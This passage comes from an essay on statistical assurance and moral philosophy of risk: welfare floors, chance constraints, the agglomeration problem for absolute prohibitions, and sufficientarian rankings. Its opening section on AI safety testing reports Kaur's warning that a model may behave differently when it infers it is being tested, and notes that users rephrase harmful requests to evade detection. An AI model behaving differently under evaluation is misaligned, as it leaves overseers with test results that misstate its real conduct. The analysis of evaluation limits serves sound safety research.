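The farmer who plants A for nine years, and C in the tenth if the spring is wet, has a 5% chance of a violation. If every test takes place in a dry spring, the policy will pass, however many tests there are. Kaur makes the general point that tests without failures put no limit on the risk in use unless we assume something that links testing to use. Kaur also compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts in the test sets resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets represent deliberate attacks.

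Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the tests and use by weighting each failure by how much more common its situation is in use than in the tests. The tester must know this ratio, and it must have an upper limit. If no situation is more than ten times as common in use as in the tests, the risk in use is at most ten times the risk in the tests, so 500 runs without a failure limit the risk in use to about 6%. If a situation that occurs in use is absent from the tests, the ratio is infinite and the tests set no limit on the risk.

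The ratio may also change after testing. Chittepu and colleagues assume that the distribution of prompts stays the same, but warn that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. Kaur warns that a model may behave differently when it infers that someone is testing it. Weighting the situations can't correct for this, because the tests would then not show how the model behaves in use.

### Reporting compliance

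A report of "no violations" is hard to interpret without knowing what the testers counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero or near-zero results that AI developers have published. OpenAI's result covers repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's counts tasks, each attempted 30 times. The developer may also have rounded a small rate down to a published 0%. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, for which Anthropic reported a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't work out what share of responses was harmful.

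*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a result of zero more informatively. An evaluation method raised no false alarms on 20 components. The paper gives a 95% upper limit of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, compares it with a 20% tolerance set beforehand, and states that the result doesn't cover new kinds of component or changed conditions.

A report on a welfare floor should state the reading, the horizon, the tolerance, the model and the sample. The farmer might write, with 95% confidence, that welfare stays at or above 50 for ten years with probability at least 95%. The evidence would be that 59 farms, chosen at random from the region where the crop will grow, had no violation in ten years. The farmer would also state the assumptions that the farms' harvests were independent and that the climate will stay the same. For an almost-sure claim, the list of possible events replaces the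 sample as the main evidence. For a claim about an average, the report also has to name the quantity averaged and the largest loss the farmer considers possible.

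## Can an absolute prohibition tolerate a small risk?

Tests and proofs can show how much risk a policy carries, but not how much a standard should allow. Moral philosophers have debated that question mainly for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on killing innocent people however much good it would do. Some critics conclude that no absolute prohibition can deal sensibly with risk. The same argument applies to a welfare floor if no gain above the floor can justify a violation.

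### The argument step by step

Huemer and Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, attack absolute prohibitions in much the same way:

1. People are often unsure whether an act is of a forbidden kind, and a moral theory should guide them in such cases.
2. The prohibition may apply whenever the act has any chance of being of that kind, only when it is certain to be, or only when the probability is above some threshold.
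3. If any chance is enough, the prohibition forbids almost everything.
4. If it takes certainty, the prohibition almost never applies.
5. If there is a threshold, someone has to justify it, and the theory can permit each of two acts while forbidding the pair.
6. So absolute prohibitions can't give acceptable guidance under risk.

Huemer supports step 2 by varying only the probability in a case. As the probability rises, the verdict must change exactly once, at zero, at one or somewhere in between. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, replies that step 6 is still a conjecture, because the critics didn't examine every rule an absolutist might adopt.

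### Any chance at all

Huemer argues that if any chance of violating an absolute prohibition makes an act wrong, a person with an absolute duty to keep promises must regard every act as wrong, because any act might break a promise they have forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries a small risk of killing a pedestrian.

Applied to a floor, this option is the almost-sure reading, but the two use different probabilities. The village's floor held with probability one only within a model, whereas Huemer's probabilities are based on all of a person's evidence, which rarely rules anything out completely.

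One defence is to prohibit only intended harm. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians will die, but can perhaps be certain of not intending their deaths. Huemer replies that someone can intend harm while being unsure whether the victim is innocent. Suppose deliberately harming a particular person, who may or may not be innocent, would do a great deal of good. Prohibiting only intended harm doesn't settle how probable the person's innocence has to be before the ban applies. It also doesn't help with a welfare floor, which concerns how people's lives go, whatever anyone intended.

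### Only certainty

A ban that applies only to acts that are certain to be forbidden is pointless, because it applies to hardly any acts. None of the three readings of a floor is this lax.

This option can also permit each of two acts but forbid doing both. Suppose one act kills an innocent person if a coin lands heads, and another kills an innocent person if the same coin lands tails. Neither act is certain to kill, so large enough benefits could justify either, but anyone who does both is certain to kill.

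### A threshold and two skiers

Jackson and Smith's best-known example concerns a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save them only by shooting the skier. The marksman's moral theory permits killing someone who is trying to kill others, but absolutely forbids killing someone who endangers others innocently. The skier may or may not know about the danger. With a threshold of 5%, the marksman may shoot if the probability that the skier is innocent is 3%.

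Now suppose a second skier is coming down another path and threatens ten other people. This skier is also innocent with probability 3%, independently of the first. Each shot alone is within the 5% threshold. But the probability that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.97², or 5.91%, so shooting both is forbidden. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem. For two independent acts with the same risk p, the combined risk is 2p − p², which stays within 5% only if p is at most about 2.5%.

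Huemer thinks the result violates a plausible principle. If it is appropriate to do A whether or not one does B, and appropriate to do B whether or not one does A, then it should be appropriate to do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases where the acts interfere with each other, such as when cutting either of two wires defuses a bomb but cutting both sets it off. The skier case is not one of these, because shooting one skier doesn't change what happens when the marksman shoots the other.

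A priority for producing something has the opposite problem. Suppose producing an artistic masterpiece takes absolute priority over relieving poverty, provided that the chance of success is above the threshold. A donor has $20,000, and two artists need $10,000 each. Each artist's chance is just below the threshold, so each grant, considered alone, is a mistake. Together, the grants raise the chance of a masterpiece above the threshold, so the donor should make both.

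A threshold resembles the high-probability reading of a floor, but Huemer's version applies to single acts, like a constraint on each year's risk. A joint constraint would count the risk of both shots together and allow the marksman to take only one. Huemer's version also requires an act below the threshold to have good enough consequences, whereas a chance constraint permits any policy within the tolerance.

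### Where the threshold comes from

If a 28% chance of breaking a promise makes an act wrong, it is odd that a 27% chance doesn't make it wrong at all. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney answers this objection by deriving a threshold from stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads, even though the second ticket pays more if the coin lands heads. Tarsney argues that nobody has a good reason to choose a dominated option.

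In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a big game but vaguely remembers promising to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. If there was no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. If there was a promise, keeping it is worth +∞ and breaking it is worth −∞, which means only that these outcomes rank above and below all others. Let p be the probability that there was a promise.

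| Level of value | Chance that painting reaches it | Chance that the game reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 − p |
| 20 | p | 1 − p |
| +∞ | p | 0 |

Painting is always at least as likely as the game to reach 5 and to reach +∞. It is at least as likely to reach 20 only if p ≥ 1 − p, so it dominates the game exactly when p is at least 0.5. If the team has a one-in-three chance of losing, and a loss would make the game worth −10, the game's chance of reaching 20 falls to ⅔(1 − p) and the threshold for p falls to 0.4.

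The derivation compares probabilities instead of averaging values, so a tiny chance of −∞ can't outweigh everything else. But a threshold of 0.5 is very lax. Tarsney concedes that a judge shouldn't feel free to punish a defendant who is innocent with probability 0.49. Dominance sets only a minimum requirement, and an absolutist can add stricter principles. Tarsney also reports that the threshold can come arbitrarily close to zero when people are very uncertain about the background value of all their options.

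The simple derivation depends on keeping the promise being infinitely good, as well as breaking it being infinitely bad. Suppose painting were worth 5 whether or not there was a promise. The game would then be more likely than painting to reach 20 whenever p was below 1, so painting would dominate only if the promise was certain. A welfare floor is more like this case, because although falling below it may be terrible, a year at 52 isn't infinitely good. Dominance alone therefore gives no useful threshold for a floor in simple cases, although Tarsney notes that the badness of a violation is enough to give one when there is background uncertainty.

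The threshold could also come from a limit on how much good the consequences can do. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach, 2019) defends absolutism with orthodox expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a model of this kind, in which saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, while killing an innocent person loses 1,000. Saving any number of lives can't justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of nearly 10%. Violating a graver prohibition loses more points, so the threshold for it is lower.

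The threshold now follows from the values, but the limit of 100 needs a defence, because it implies that saving one more life matters less when many others are safe. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, suggests that the value of doing good depends partly on not doing wrong to achieve it. This could explain why benefits from torturing a child count for little, however many people receive them. It less easily explains why the same benefits should lose value when the act carries only a small risk.

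### Assessing each person's case separately

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch defend thresholds by asking what each person can object to. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's account of their reply, the limit applies to the risk of violating each individual's rights, not to the risk that somebody's rights are violated. Each skier faces a 3% risk of being killed while innocent, so neither has a complaint under a 5% threshold. The risk that at least one innocent skier is killed is 5.91%, but no individual faces that risk, so the marksman may shoot both.

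This reply doesn't help when several risks fall on the same person. Lee-Stronach describes a patient with three life-threatening conditions that each need a separate treatment. If each treatment has an independent 3% risk of harm, the doctor may give any one of them, but all three together carry an 8.7% risk. A floor for one farmer over ten years has the same structure, since every year's risk falls on the same farmer.

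Huemer also objects that the reply can favour spreading a risk over more people. Suppose the limit is 10% and a soldier can end a war in one of two ways, each of which would save far more lives than it took. The soldier can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million civilians. Each civilian's risk is exactly 10%, so the rule permits destroying a city but forbids shooting the brother. A limit on individual risk can't be the whole standard, because it doesn't depend on how many people will die.

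### One choice or two

Tarsney instead denies that the pair of shots needs its own assessment. On this view, which Tarsney calls Minimalism, only the risks of single choices matter morally, and a combination of choices is permissible if each choice is. The marksman may shoot the first skier and may shoot the second, and so may shoot both.

Jackson and Smith anticipated a reply like this and imagined a marksman good enough to kill both skiers with one bullet. The shot is a single act with a risk of 5.91%, but it would be strange to forbid it while permitting two separate shots. Tarsney answers that the marksman still makes two choices, one about each skier, and carries them out with one movement. But if the marksman can only shoot both skiers or neither, there is only one choice, and its risk exceeds the threshold. So the same shot is permissible only if the marksman could have shot each skier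 separately. Tarsney admits this is very counterintuitive.

Tarsney argues that every absolutist has to accept something similar, and supports this with a series of cases:

- One person takes a 1% risk of killing an innocent person in order to save ten others.
- A thousand people each do this independently, so that at least one innocent death is about 99.996% certain.
- One person does it a thousand times over a lifetime.
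- The same person takes all thousand risks at once.
- The person uses a master button that does the work of a thousand separate ones.
- The master button is the only one, so there is a single choice.
- The risks are linked so that exactly ten innocent people will die.
- The person knows the names of the ten.

Someone who permits the first case and sees no important difference between any case and the next must permit killing ten known innocent people to save 10,000, so an absolutist has to stop somewhere in the sequence. Stopping at the lifetime series would mean forbidding one person a risk that another may take, merely because the first person has used up a "moral risk budget". Tarsney finds this implausible and thinks the least bad place to stop is the step that combines a thousand choices into one.

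A joint chance constraint is a budget of this kind. Its plausibility may depend on whom it protects. It seems unfair to let a stranger die because the rescuer took risks for other people years ago. It is less strange for a farmer who has already planned nine risky harvests to be more careful with the tenth, because all ten risks fall on the same person.

### Ignoring small probabilities

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) argues that absolute priorities can give satisfactory guidance under risk. In its main example, an official must decide whether to raise the speed limit for self-driving cars, and pedestrians' safety takes absolute priority over passengers' pleasure. The official therefore scores each outcome separately for safety and pleasure, compares the options' expected safety scores first, and considers expected pleasure only to break a tie. Alcaraz's learning agent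 ranked compliance and reward in the same way.

On its own, this ranking makes the official extremely cautious. Suppose raising the limit has a 0.1% chance of making pedestrians careless, with a safety loss of 1,000. Keeping the old limit has a 45% chance of leaving them careless, with a loss of 2. The expected loss is 1 for raising the limit and 0.9 for keeping it, so the official must keep it, however much passengers would enjoy the higher one. Martin Smith gives a more everyday case in *How to Model Lexical Priority*. If preventing deaths takes absolute priority over relieving headaches, nobody may drive to a pharmacy for a friend's painkillers, even if the risk of a fatal accident is one in ten million.

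Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring possibilities that are too improbable. If the official ignores the 0.1% chance, raising the limit has no expected safety loss and is the better option. The threshold for ignoring a possibility can depend on how much is at stake and how much time there is to decide.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological Decision Theory*, objects that ignoring small probabilities makes the verdict depend on how one divides up the possibilities. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, each want to test a missile that has a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting civilians. Both ignore any possibility with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will kill 100 people, so he has to take the 0.4% chance into account and may not test it. Doris's missile has a 0.2% chance of malfunctioning and killing 99 people, and a 0.2% chance of malfunctioning and killing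 101. She ignores both possibilities and may go ahead. If a missile could go wrong in enough different ways, each with a probability below 0.3%, even a very dangerous test would be permissible.

The farmer has the same problem with a threshold of 1%. Crop B has a 4.9% chance of at least one bad year in ten, which is too high to ignore. But the chance that year four is the only bad year is 0.48%, and the same is true of every other year. A farmer who lists the years separately can ignore all ten possibilities, and also the chance of two or more bad years, which is below 1% too.

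Lee-Stronach's threshold compares the probability of each possibility with that of the most probable one, but Barrington argues that this is no better. Suppose an act is safe with probability 99.8%, and the remaining 0.2% is just small enough to ignore. If a morally irrelevant coin toss divides the safe outcome into two equally likely versions, the most probable outcome has a probability of only 49.9%, and the danger is twice as probable relative to it. The act may then be forbidden, although it is no more dangerous than before.

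In Martin Smith's version of the problem, one pill in a pile of ten million is poisoned and the rest are painkillers. If chances below one in five million can be ignored, so can the chance of picking the poisoned pill. But the chance of picking any other particular pill is just as small, so someone who lists the outcomes pill by pill has to ignore all of them and has nothing left to base a decision on. Smith suggests ignoring outcomes that would be sufficiently abnormal, whatever their probability.

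Ignoring a possibility also means ignoring how bad it is. Barrington imagines a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone is small enough to ignore, the driver has no reason to prefer an ordinary car. Similarly, a farmer who ignores any risk below 1% when choosing a crop for one year will plant crop D, because the chance of a catastrophic harvest is 0.5%.

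The farmer could lower the threshold because a year at −1,000 is so serious. But if the lower threshold applied to the whole decision, crop B's bad years would count again, and the farmer would plant A. Adding D, which the farmer would never plant, would then switch the choice from B to A. Barrington uses an example about vaccines to raise this objection to adjustable thresholds.

Barrington proposes excluding options instead of possibilities. The decision-maker first removes every option whose expected violation of duty is too serious, then chooses the remaining option with the highest expected value. For a floor, this amounts to a limit on average cost, so it can exclude the nuclear car and allow the ordinary one. Patrick Hawley's earlier rule, which Lee-Stronach discusses, removes options whose probability of a violation is too high, so it has the same form as a chance constraint.

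Rules of this kind may exclude every option. Lee-Stronach describes a doctor who must give each of thirty patients one of two drugs. For each patient, the better drug has a 90% chance of working and otherwise does harm. Even if the doctor always chooses the better drug, the chance of harming at least one patient is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. A rule against any treatment plan with more than a 95% chance of harming someone would therefore exclude every plan, and the doctor would need another rule, such as choosing the plan with the lowest risk.

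### Whole policies and the choice of horizon

The agglomeration problem disappears if the threshold applies to everything a person does over some period. The marksman then chooses a single policy for both shots, and "shoot both" fails because its risk is 5.91%. Whether each shot is permissible now depends on whether he takes the other, so Huemer's principle no longer applies.

Huemer thinks this is reasonable for two acts but not for thousands. Suppose the threshold for punishing an innocent person is 5%, and an exceptionally cautious court convicts only when the probability of innocence is at most a thousandth of that, or one in 20,000. If every case is at that limit and the cases are independent, the total risk that at least one convicted person is innocent passes 5% with the 1,026th conviction. A country with a million such convictions would punish 50 innocent people on average. Applied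 to the total risk, the threshold would forbid almost any criminal justice system in a large society.

The standard of proof also depends on whose acts count toward the total. If the total includes every court, each conviction anywhere raises the standard for the next defendant. If each juror counts only their own past verdicts, one juror might convict at a 95% probability of guilt, while another, who once convicted someone with a 4% chance of innocence, might need 99%. Both results are unfair to defendants because their treatment would depend on other people's trials.

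Lee-Stronach proves a general version of the problem. Some theories permit certain risky acts and forbid others based only on each act's own possible outcomes and their probabilities. Any such theory needs a cut-off, and acts that each fall within the cut-off can together form a policy that exceeds it. This holds whether the cut-off applies to a probability, an average or a variance. Absolutists can avoid this result by comparing the available options, as the official does with the two scores.

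Assessing whole policies therefore means that the marksman no longer needs to know whether two shots are one act or two, but does need to know which shots belong to the same policy. A planner who assesses each month separately can permit risks that they would forbid if they assessed the whole year together. The original problem returns if the period is short enough, while a long enough period rules out almost every risk.

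The horizon is easier to set for a floor that protects one person than for a court. It ends naturally with the person's life, or with the period for which someone is responsible for their welfare. A court has no comparable stopping point, because new defendants keep arriving and none has a special connection to the others.

### What each reading can take from the debate

Of the three readings, only the almost-sure one always avoids the agglomeration problem, because risks of zero add up to zero. The objection that it forbids everything is strong when the standard covers every conceivable accident, but much weaker when the standard refers to a stated model and a safe option exists, such as crop A for the farmer. An absolutist who accepts no risk of violation can defend this version, but must also defend the model.

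The skier example is a good reason not to apply the high-probability reading to single acts. The reading is more defensible when applied to a whole policy over a period that matters for some independent reason. The debate gives little guidance on how high the required probability should be. Tarsney's 0.5 is far too lax for a serious floor, and a threshold based on limited benefits is only as well justified as the limits placed on those benefits.

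Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute priority. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, a probability p of a violation counts with weight p × W. This resolves the difficulty with the two shots, because if the benefit of each outweighs 3% of W, the benefits of both outweigh 6% of W, and the combined risk counts for at most that much. The weight p × W is an average, but Huemer weighs it against benefits, like the fixed penalty per violation. A cap on the average has the same problem as a cap on the probability, since two acts that each have 0.03 expected violations together exceed a limit of 0.05.

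Huemer gives a violation a finite weight, W, so a large enough benefit can justify even a certain violation. He finds this acceptable because W can be so large that only extreme circumstances would outweigh it, and he sees no evidence that favours an absolute ban over a very large W.

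## Who falls below the floor, how far, and whether together

Huemer assigns each violation a fixed weight, so ten violations have the same total weight whether ten people suffer one each or one person suffers all ten, and whether they would happen together or separately. Both differences could matter in a standard that protects many people.

### A hundred farms and three water supplies

Suppose a council has to supply 100 farms with water for a year. A farmer with enough water has a welfare of 60, a farmer without it has 45, and the floor is 50. The council is considering three plans (plan D has no connection with crop D):

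- Plan D gives each farm its own well, which has a 10% chance of running dry, independently of the others.
- Plan E builds a canal that can't reach ten of the farms, and everyone knows which ten.
- Plan F builds one reservoir for all the farms, with a 10% chance of running dry.

Each plan leaves an average of ten farmers five points below the floor, so the expected total shortfall is 50 points in all three.

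| Measure | D (wells) | E (canal) | F (reservoir) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total shortfall | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that nobody is below the floor | 0.00003 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Chance that more than 15 people are below it | 0.04 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Highest risk for any one person | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest expected welfare of any one person | 58.5 | 45 | 58.5 |

No plan meets the floor almost surely. If the council requires a 90% chance that nobody falls below the floor, only F passes, although F is the only plan with any real chance of putting all 100 farmers below it at once. The chance that at least one person falls cannot be lower than the highest individual risk. When everyone has the same risk, the two are equal only if everyone falls together, so this constraint favours plans in which the farmers fall together over plans in which they fall separately.

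The effect can outweigh a large difference in safety. If better wells each had only a 1% chance of running dry, an average of one farmer would fall below the floor instead of ten. But the chance that nobody fell would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which is still lower than the reservoir's 0.9.

When risks are independent, the constraint also becomes stricter as the population grows, much as it does with a longer horizon. For a 95% chance that nobody falls below the floor, each person's risk can be at most about one in 2,000 in a group of 100, and one in 20 million in a group of a million. If a 101st farmer lived on a hill that no plan could supply, every plan would have a zero chance of keeping everyone above the floor. The council then couldn't use the constraint to choose between plans for the other 100 farmers.

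The council could limit each person's risk to 10% instead. D and F would pass, but E would fail because ten of its farmers are certain to fall below the floor. Or the council could limit large disasters by requiring a 95% chance that at most 15 farmers fall below the floor. D and E would then pass, and F would fail.

### Counting heads

A planner could also maximise the sum of everyone's chances of reaching the floor. This sum is the expected number of people at or above the floor, so Adler and colleagues call the resulting ranking the ex post headcount ordering. D, E and F tie on it, because 90 farmers are expected to reach the floor in each.

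Suppose the floor is 100, one person is at 99 and another is at 1. The planner can raise the first person by one point or the second by 98. Only the first person would reach the floor, so a planner who maximises the expected number of people at or above the floor helps that person. The planner would do so even if that help had only a 1% chance of working, because the second person has no chance of reaching the floor.

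Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, uses the name "inverted priority objection" for the complaint that a small benefit that brings a better-off person up to the threshold counts for more than a large benefit that leaves a worse-off person below it. He cites Shields's *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (2012) and Casal's *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), among others.

Defenders of sufficiency mostly agree that this is unacceptable. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (Benbaji 2005) considers two people who can't reach the threshold whatever anyone does. On a pure headcount, it makes no difference that one dies painfully at ten and the other quickly and painlessly at twenty. Benbaji regards the headcount as an uncharitable reading of the doctrine. Shields argues that a sufficiency principle needs to claim only that there are weighty reasons to secure enough for people, and that the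 reasons to benefit them further change in kind once they have enough. Neither requires a planner to count heads. *Sufficiency, Nature, and the Future* (Casal 2024) describes sufficiency as favouring a starving stranger over one who is merely peckish, because people's claims weaken as they get closer to having enough.

A headcount can also justify taking from people who are already below the floor. When the reservoir runs dry under plan F, all 100 farmers are at 45. If the council could move welfare between farms, it could take 45 points from each of ten farmers and give five points to each of the other 90. Ninety farmers would then be at 50 and ten at zero. The headcount of farmers who reach the floor would rise from zero to 90, although the total shortfall would still be 500 points.

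Counting how many people fall below a threshold is more plausible when crossing the threshold itself makes the difference, as in military triage. Segall's *What is the Point of Sufficiency?* describes medics who first treat the soldiers they can quickly return to battle, rather than those with the worst injuries. But they do this for the good of the army, whereas a welfare floor exists to protect the people below it.

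The same objection applies to the chances of a single person. In one of Segall's cases, the threshold is 20 and a patient, Agnes, is equally likely to be at 0 or at 11. The first treatment would raise her to 10 if she is at 0 but wouldn't help if she is at 11. The second would raise her to 21 if she is at 11 but wouldn't help if she is at 0. Her expected welfare is 10.5 with either treatment. Maximising her chance of reaching the threshold means choosing the second, which has a 50% chance of leaving her at 0, while the first guarantees at least 10.

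In *Sufficientarianism*, Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani study a headcount of chances, the number of people with a "good enough" chance of success. If a 90% chance of reaching the floor is good enough, the count is 100 farmers under D and F and 90 under E. If the standard is 95%, the count falls to zero under D and F but stays at 90 under E, so the ranking reverses. This method also has the original problem, since raising one person's chance from 89% to 90% can count for more than raising another's from 1% to 89%.

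### Expected insufficiency

Measuring how far people fall avoids these results. Adler and colleagues use this approach to extend sufficientarianism to risk. They list the possible states of the world, each with a probability πₛ, and write uᵢₛ for the welfare of person i in state s and θ for the threshold. A continuous function g, which always rises with welfare, determines how much each level of welfare counts. For each plan, the planner calculates

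Σₛ πₛ Σᵢ [g(uᵢₛ) − g(θ)],

where the inner sum includes only the people who are below θ in state s. The result is zero or negative, and the plan with the higher result is better. If two plans tie, the planner compares the same sum for the people above θ. Adler and colleagues call this ex post sufficientarianism, because it evaluates what people end up with in each state and only then averages over the states.

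If g(u) = u, the first sum is the expected total shortfall with a minus sign. The planner can give deep shortfalls extra weight by setting g(u) = −(θ − u)² below the threshold. One person ten points below the threshold then counts as much as four people five points below. With this weighting, the transfer in the dry year would be much worse than doing nothing, because the sum of squared shortfalls would rise from 2,500 to 25,000. With a floor of 50, a 2% chance of a year at zero would count fifty times as much as a certain year at 49, although the expected shortfall is the same.

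An ex ante version would reverse the two steps, first calculating each person's expected welfare and then adding up the shortfalls in those expectations. D and F would have no insufficiency, since everyone's expected welfare is 58.5 in both, while E would have an insufficiency of 50 points. The ex post version ranks D, E and F equally for every g because, on average, each leaves ten farmers at 45 and 90 at 60.

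### Absolute priority and the single score

Ex post sufficientarianism gives absolute priority to people below the threshold, because welfare above it only breaks ties. This conflicts with the social expected utility hypothesis, a standard assumption that a planner can score every outcome with a single number and rank plans by their average score. Adler and colleagues prove that no ranking can satisfy the hypothesis, absolute priority and the Pareto principle for cases without risk, under which an outcome is better if some people gain and nobody loses.

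For the proof, suppose one farmer's welfare is *a*, somewhere between 49 and 50, while the other 99 farmers are either all at 51 or all at 52. By the Pareto principle, the outcome with 52 has a higher score than the outcome with 51, so there is a gap between the two scores for each value of *a*. By absolute priority, the slightest rise in *a* outweighs any change for the other 99, so the gap for a higher *a* lies entirely above the gap for a lower one. Each gap contains at least one fraction, so there would have to be a different fraction for every number between 49 and 50. This is impossible, because fractions can be put in a numbered list and the numbers between 49 and 50 cannot.

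Adler and colleagues respond by scoring welfare below the threshold separately from welfare above it and comparing the below-threshold scores first, much as Alcaraz's agent ranked violations before rewards. They warn that this can cause sudden large changes in policy. For example, if two plans have the same expected shortfall, the one with more welfare above the threshold is better. But if that plan had an added one-in-a-billion chance of leaving one farmer at 49, it would become the worse plan, however much welfare it offered above the threshold.

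The upper-limit version avoids this conflict by ignoring welfare above the threshold. The planner minimises expected insufficiency, a single score that changes smoothly. If g(u) = u, this means minimising the mean total shortfall, which is one of the expectation readings. But the planner then has no reason to prefer everyone at 1,000 to everyone at 51.

### Risks that people would accept

One argument for judging prospects is that people may have good reason to accept a risk of falling below the floor. Suppose the council can either guarantee all 100 farmers a welfare of 50 or choose a gamble that almost certainly gives all of them 100 but has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving all of them at 45. The gamble gives everyone an expected welfare of almost 100, but ex post sufficientarianism and the almost-sure reading both favour the guarantee, because only the gamble has any expected shortfall.

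Adler and colleagues prove that every ranking with absolute priority conflicts with the principle that a plan is better if everyone faces the same risk and has a higher expected welfare. Absolute priority first compares the two plans with welfare capped at 50. The capped gamble gives everyone 50 or, very rarely, 45, so everyone's expected welfare is slightly below the guaranteed 50. The principle therefore ranks the guarantee above the capped gamble, and absolute priority then ranks it above the original gamble too. But the principle also ranks the original gamble above the guarantee. The upper-limit version has the same problem because it also gives absolute priority to welfare below the threshold.

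Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, makes the related objection that if no benefit above the threshold can outweigh a benefit below it, a society has to spend its remaining resources on ever harder cases, and nobody can live above the threshold. Absolute priority under risk makes this worse, because the hard cases then include people who will probably never fall below it.

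Segall describes a similar conflict for one patient, Bob, whose welfare is equally likely to be 19 or 21. The threshold is again 20. One treatment would raise him to 21 if he is at 19, and the other would raise him to 30 if he is at 21. The first guarantees that he ends up at 21, while the second leaves him at either 19 or 30, an average of 24.5. If Bob is in a coma, absolute priority requires his guardian to choose the first treatment. But Segall thinks the second is plausibly in Bob's best interests, and no one else is affected, so the first seems to be better for nobody.

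A sufficientarian could reply that sufficiency applies only to conflicts between people. Segall answers that the priority can't rest on how much the recipient gains, because a spoonful of caviar may give a rich person as much as a hungry one. It must rest on some impersonal value, and it is hard to see why that value would disappear when only one person is affected. But Segall assumes that rational people maximise expected utility, and concedes that a very risk-averse Bob would choose the safe treatment. If the numbers measure how well Bob's life goes and don't reflect his attitude to risk, it may be reasonable for him to prefer a certain 21.

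A better reply is to keep judging outcomes but give up absolute priority. Knight suggests a weighted sufficientarianism, in which securing enough has extra weight but other goals can outweigh it. If each point below the floor counts three times as much as a point above it, the council can accept the one-in-a-million gamble. But it would still sometimes choose an option that gives everyone lower expected welfare. For example, it would choose a certain 50 over an equal chance of 45 or 56, which has a mean of 50.5, because the possible loss of five points counts as 15 and outweighs the possible gain of six. Knight also points out that someone has to specify the weight.

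### Fair chances

Another argument for judging prospects is that chances can be shared fairly when outcomes can't. If the canal under plan E can supply any 90 farms, the council could draw lots to choose the ten that go without water. Ten farmers would still end up at 45, but everyone would have had the same 90% chance of 60. The ex post formula doesn't distinguish this lottery from plan E. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a similar case to argue that judging outcomes alone leaves out fairness.

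The main reply is that the lottery doesn't make its losers better off. The ten farmers without water have the same welfare as the ten in plan E, and a fair draw can't make up for a lack of food. If fairness matters, the council can treat it as a separate reason to draw lots once it has reduced the shortfall as far as it can. A planner who judges outcomes can accept this without using expected welfare to decide whether people have enough.

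Under the fairness argument, the verdict also depends on what information is used to calculate the chances. Suppose ten farms have poisoned soil, but nobody knows which ones. Based on what the council knows, each farmer has a 10% chance of falling below the floor and an expected welfare of 58.5, so the plan passes an ex ante standard. A soil test would identify the ten farms, and the same plan would then fail. A planner could therefore meet the standard by not testing, even if the results would make it possible to help those farmers.

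A defender of the ex ante view can reply that only real chances count, not chances that reflect the planner's ignorance. In this case, the soil is already poisoned, so the ten farmers never had a real chance of avoiding it. But then a planner has to know which risks are still open before applying the standard, which can be hard with something like an undiagnosed disease.

### What a good average leaves out

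The case for judging outcomes is that people live at their actual welfare, not their expected welfare. In plan F's dry year, every farmer is at 45, even though each had an expected welfare of 58.5. Adler and colleagues also object that a good average can hide a rare catastrophe, as it did for crop D. Suppose each of a million people has a 99% chance of a welfare of 70 and a 1% chance of −1,000. Everyone's expected welfare is 59.3, so there is no insufficiency under the ex ante version, although about 10,000 people will end up at −1,000 if the risks are independent.

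An opponent can reply that a planner has to choose before outcomes are known, so a standard that judges only outcomes gives no guidance. Segall illustrates this with a view on which lifting people over the threshold matters most. If the threshold is 20, raising Agnes from 11 to 21 takes priority over raising Clare from 9 to 19. It would be strange if the view gave no guidance just because there was a 1% chance that Agnes was really at 9 and would reach only 19.

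Segall proposes doing whatever gives the best prospects of achieving what the view values. He calls this ex ante sufficientarianism. Adler and colleagues call their method ex post, but it is a version of Segall's. The planner judges each outcome by how many people have enough, or by how far they fall short, and then averages across outcomes. The two labels refer to different parts of the same procedure. The method answers the objection because a planner can apply it before the outcome is known. But it also treats a 10% chance that 100 people fall below the floor the same as a certainty that ten people do.

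### Sharing the same fate

Adler and colleagues defend this indifference with an example. Ann's welfare is 2 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Bob can have the same outcomes as Ann, or the reverse. His chances are the same either way, and the choice doesn't affect Ann, so Adler and colleagues conclude that both arrangements are equally good. D and F differ in the same way, because each farmer's risk is 10% under both plans.

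Another economist, Marc Fleurbaey, prefers that Ann and Bob win or lose together, because their outcomes are then equal. His approach converts each outcome into the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages these levels over the states. If this level is the geometric mean, F scores 58.5, while D and E both score about 58.30, with D slightly ahead. F is best because everyone ends up equal whether or not the reservoir runs dry. Fleurbaey's approach therefore agrees with the constraint on "nobody falls" about F, but for a different reason.

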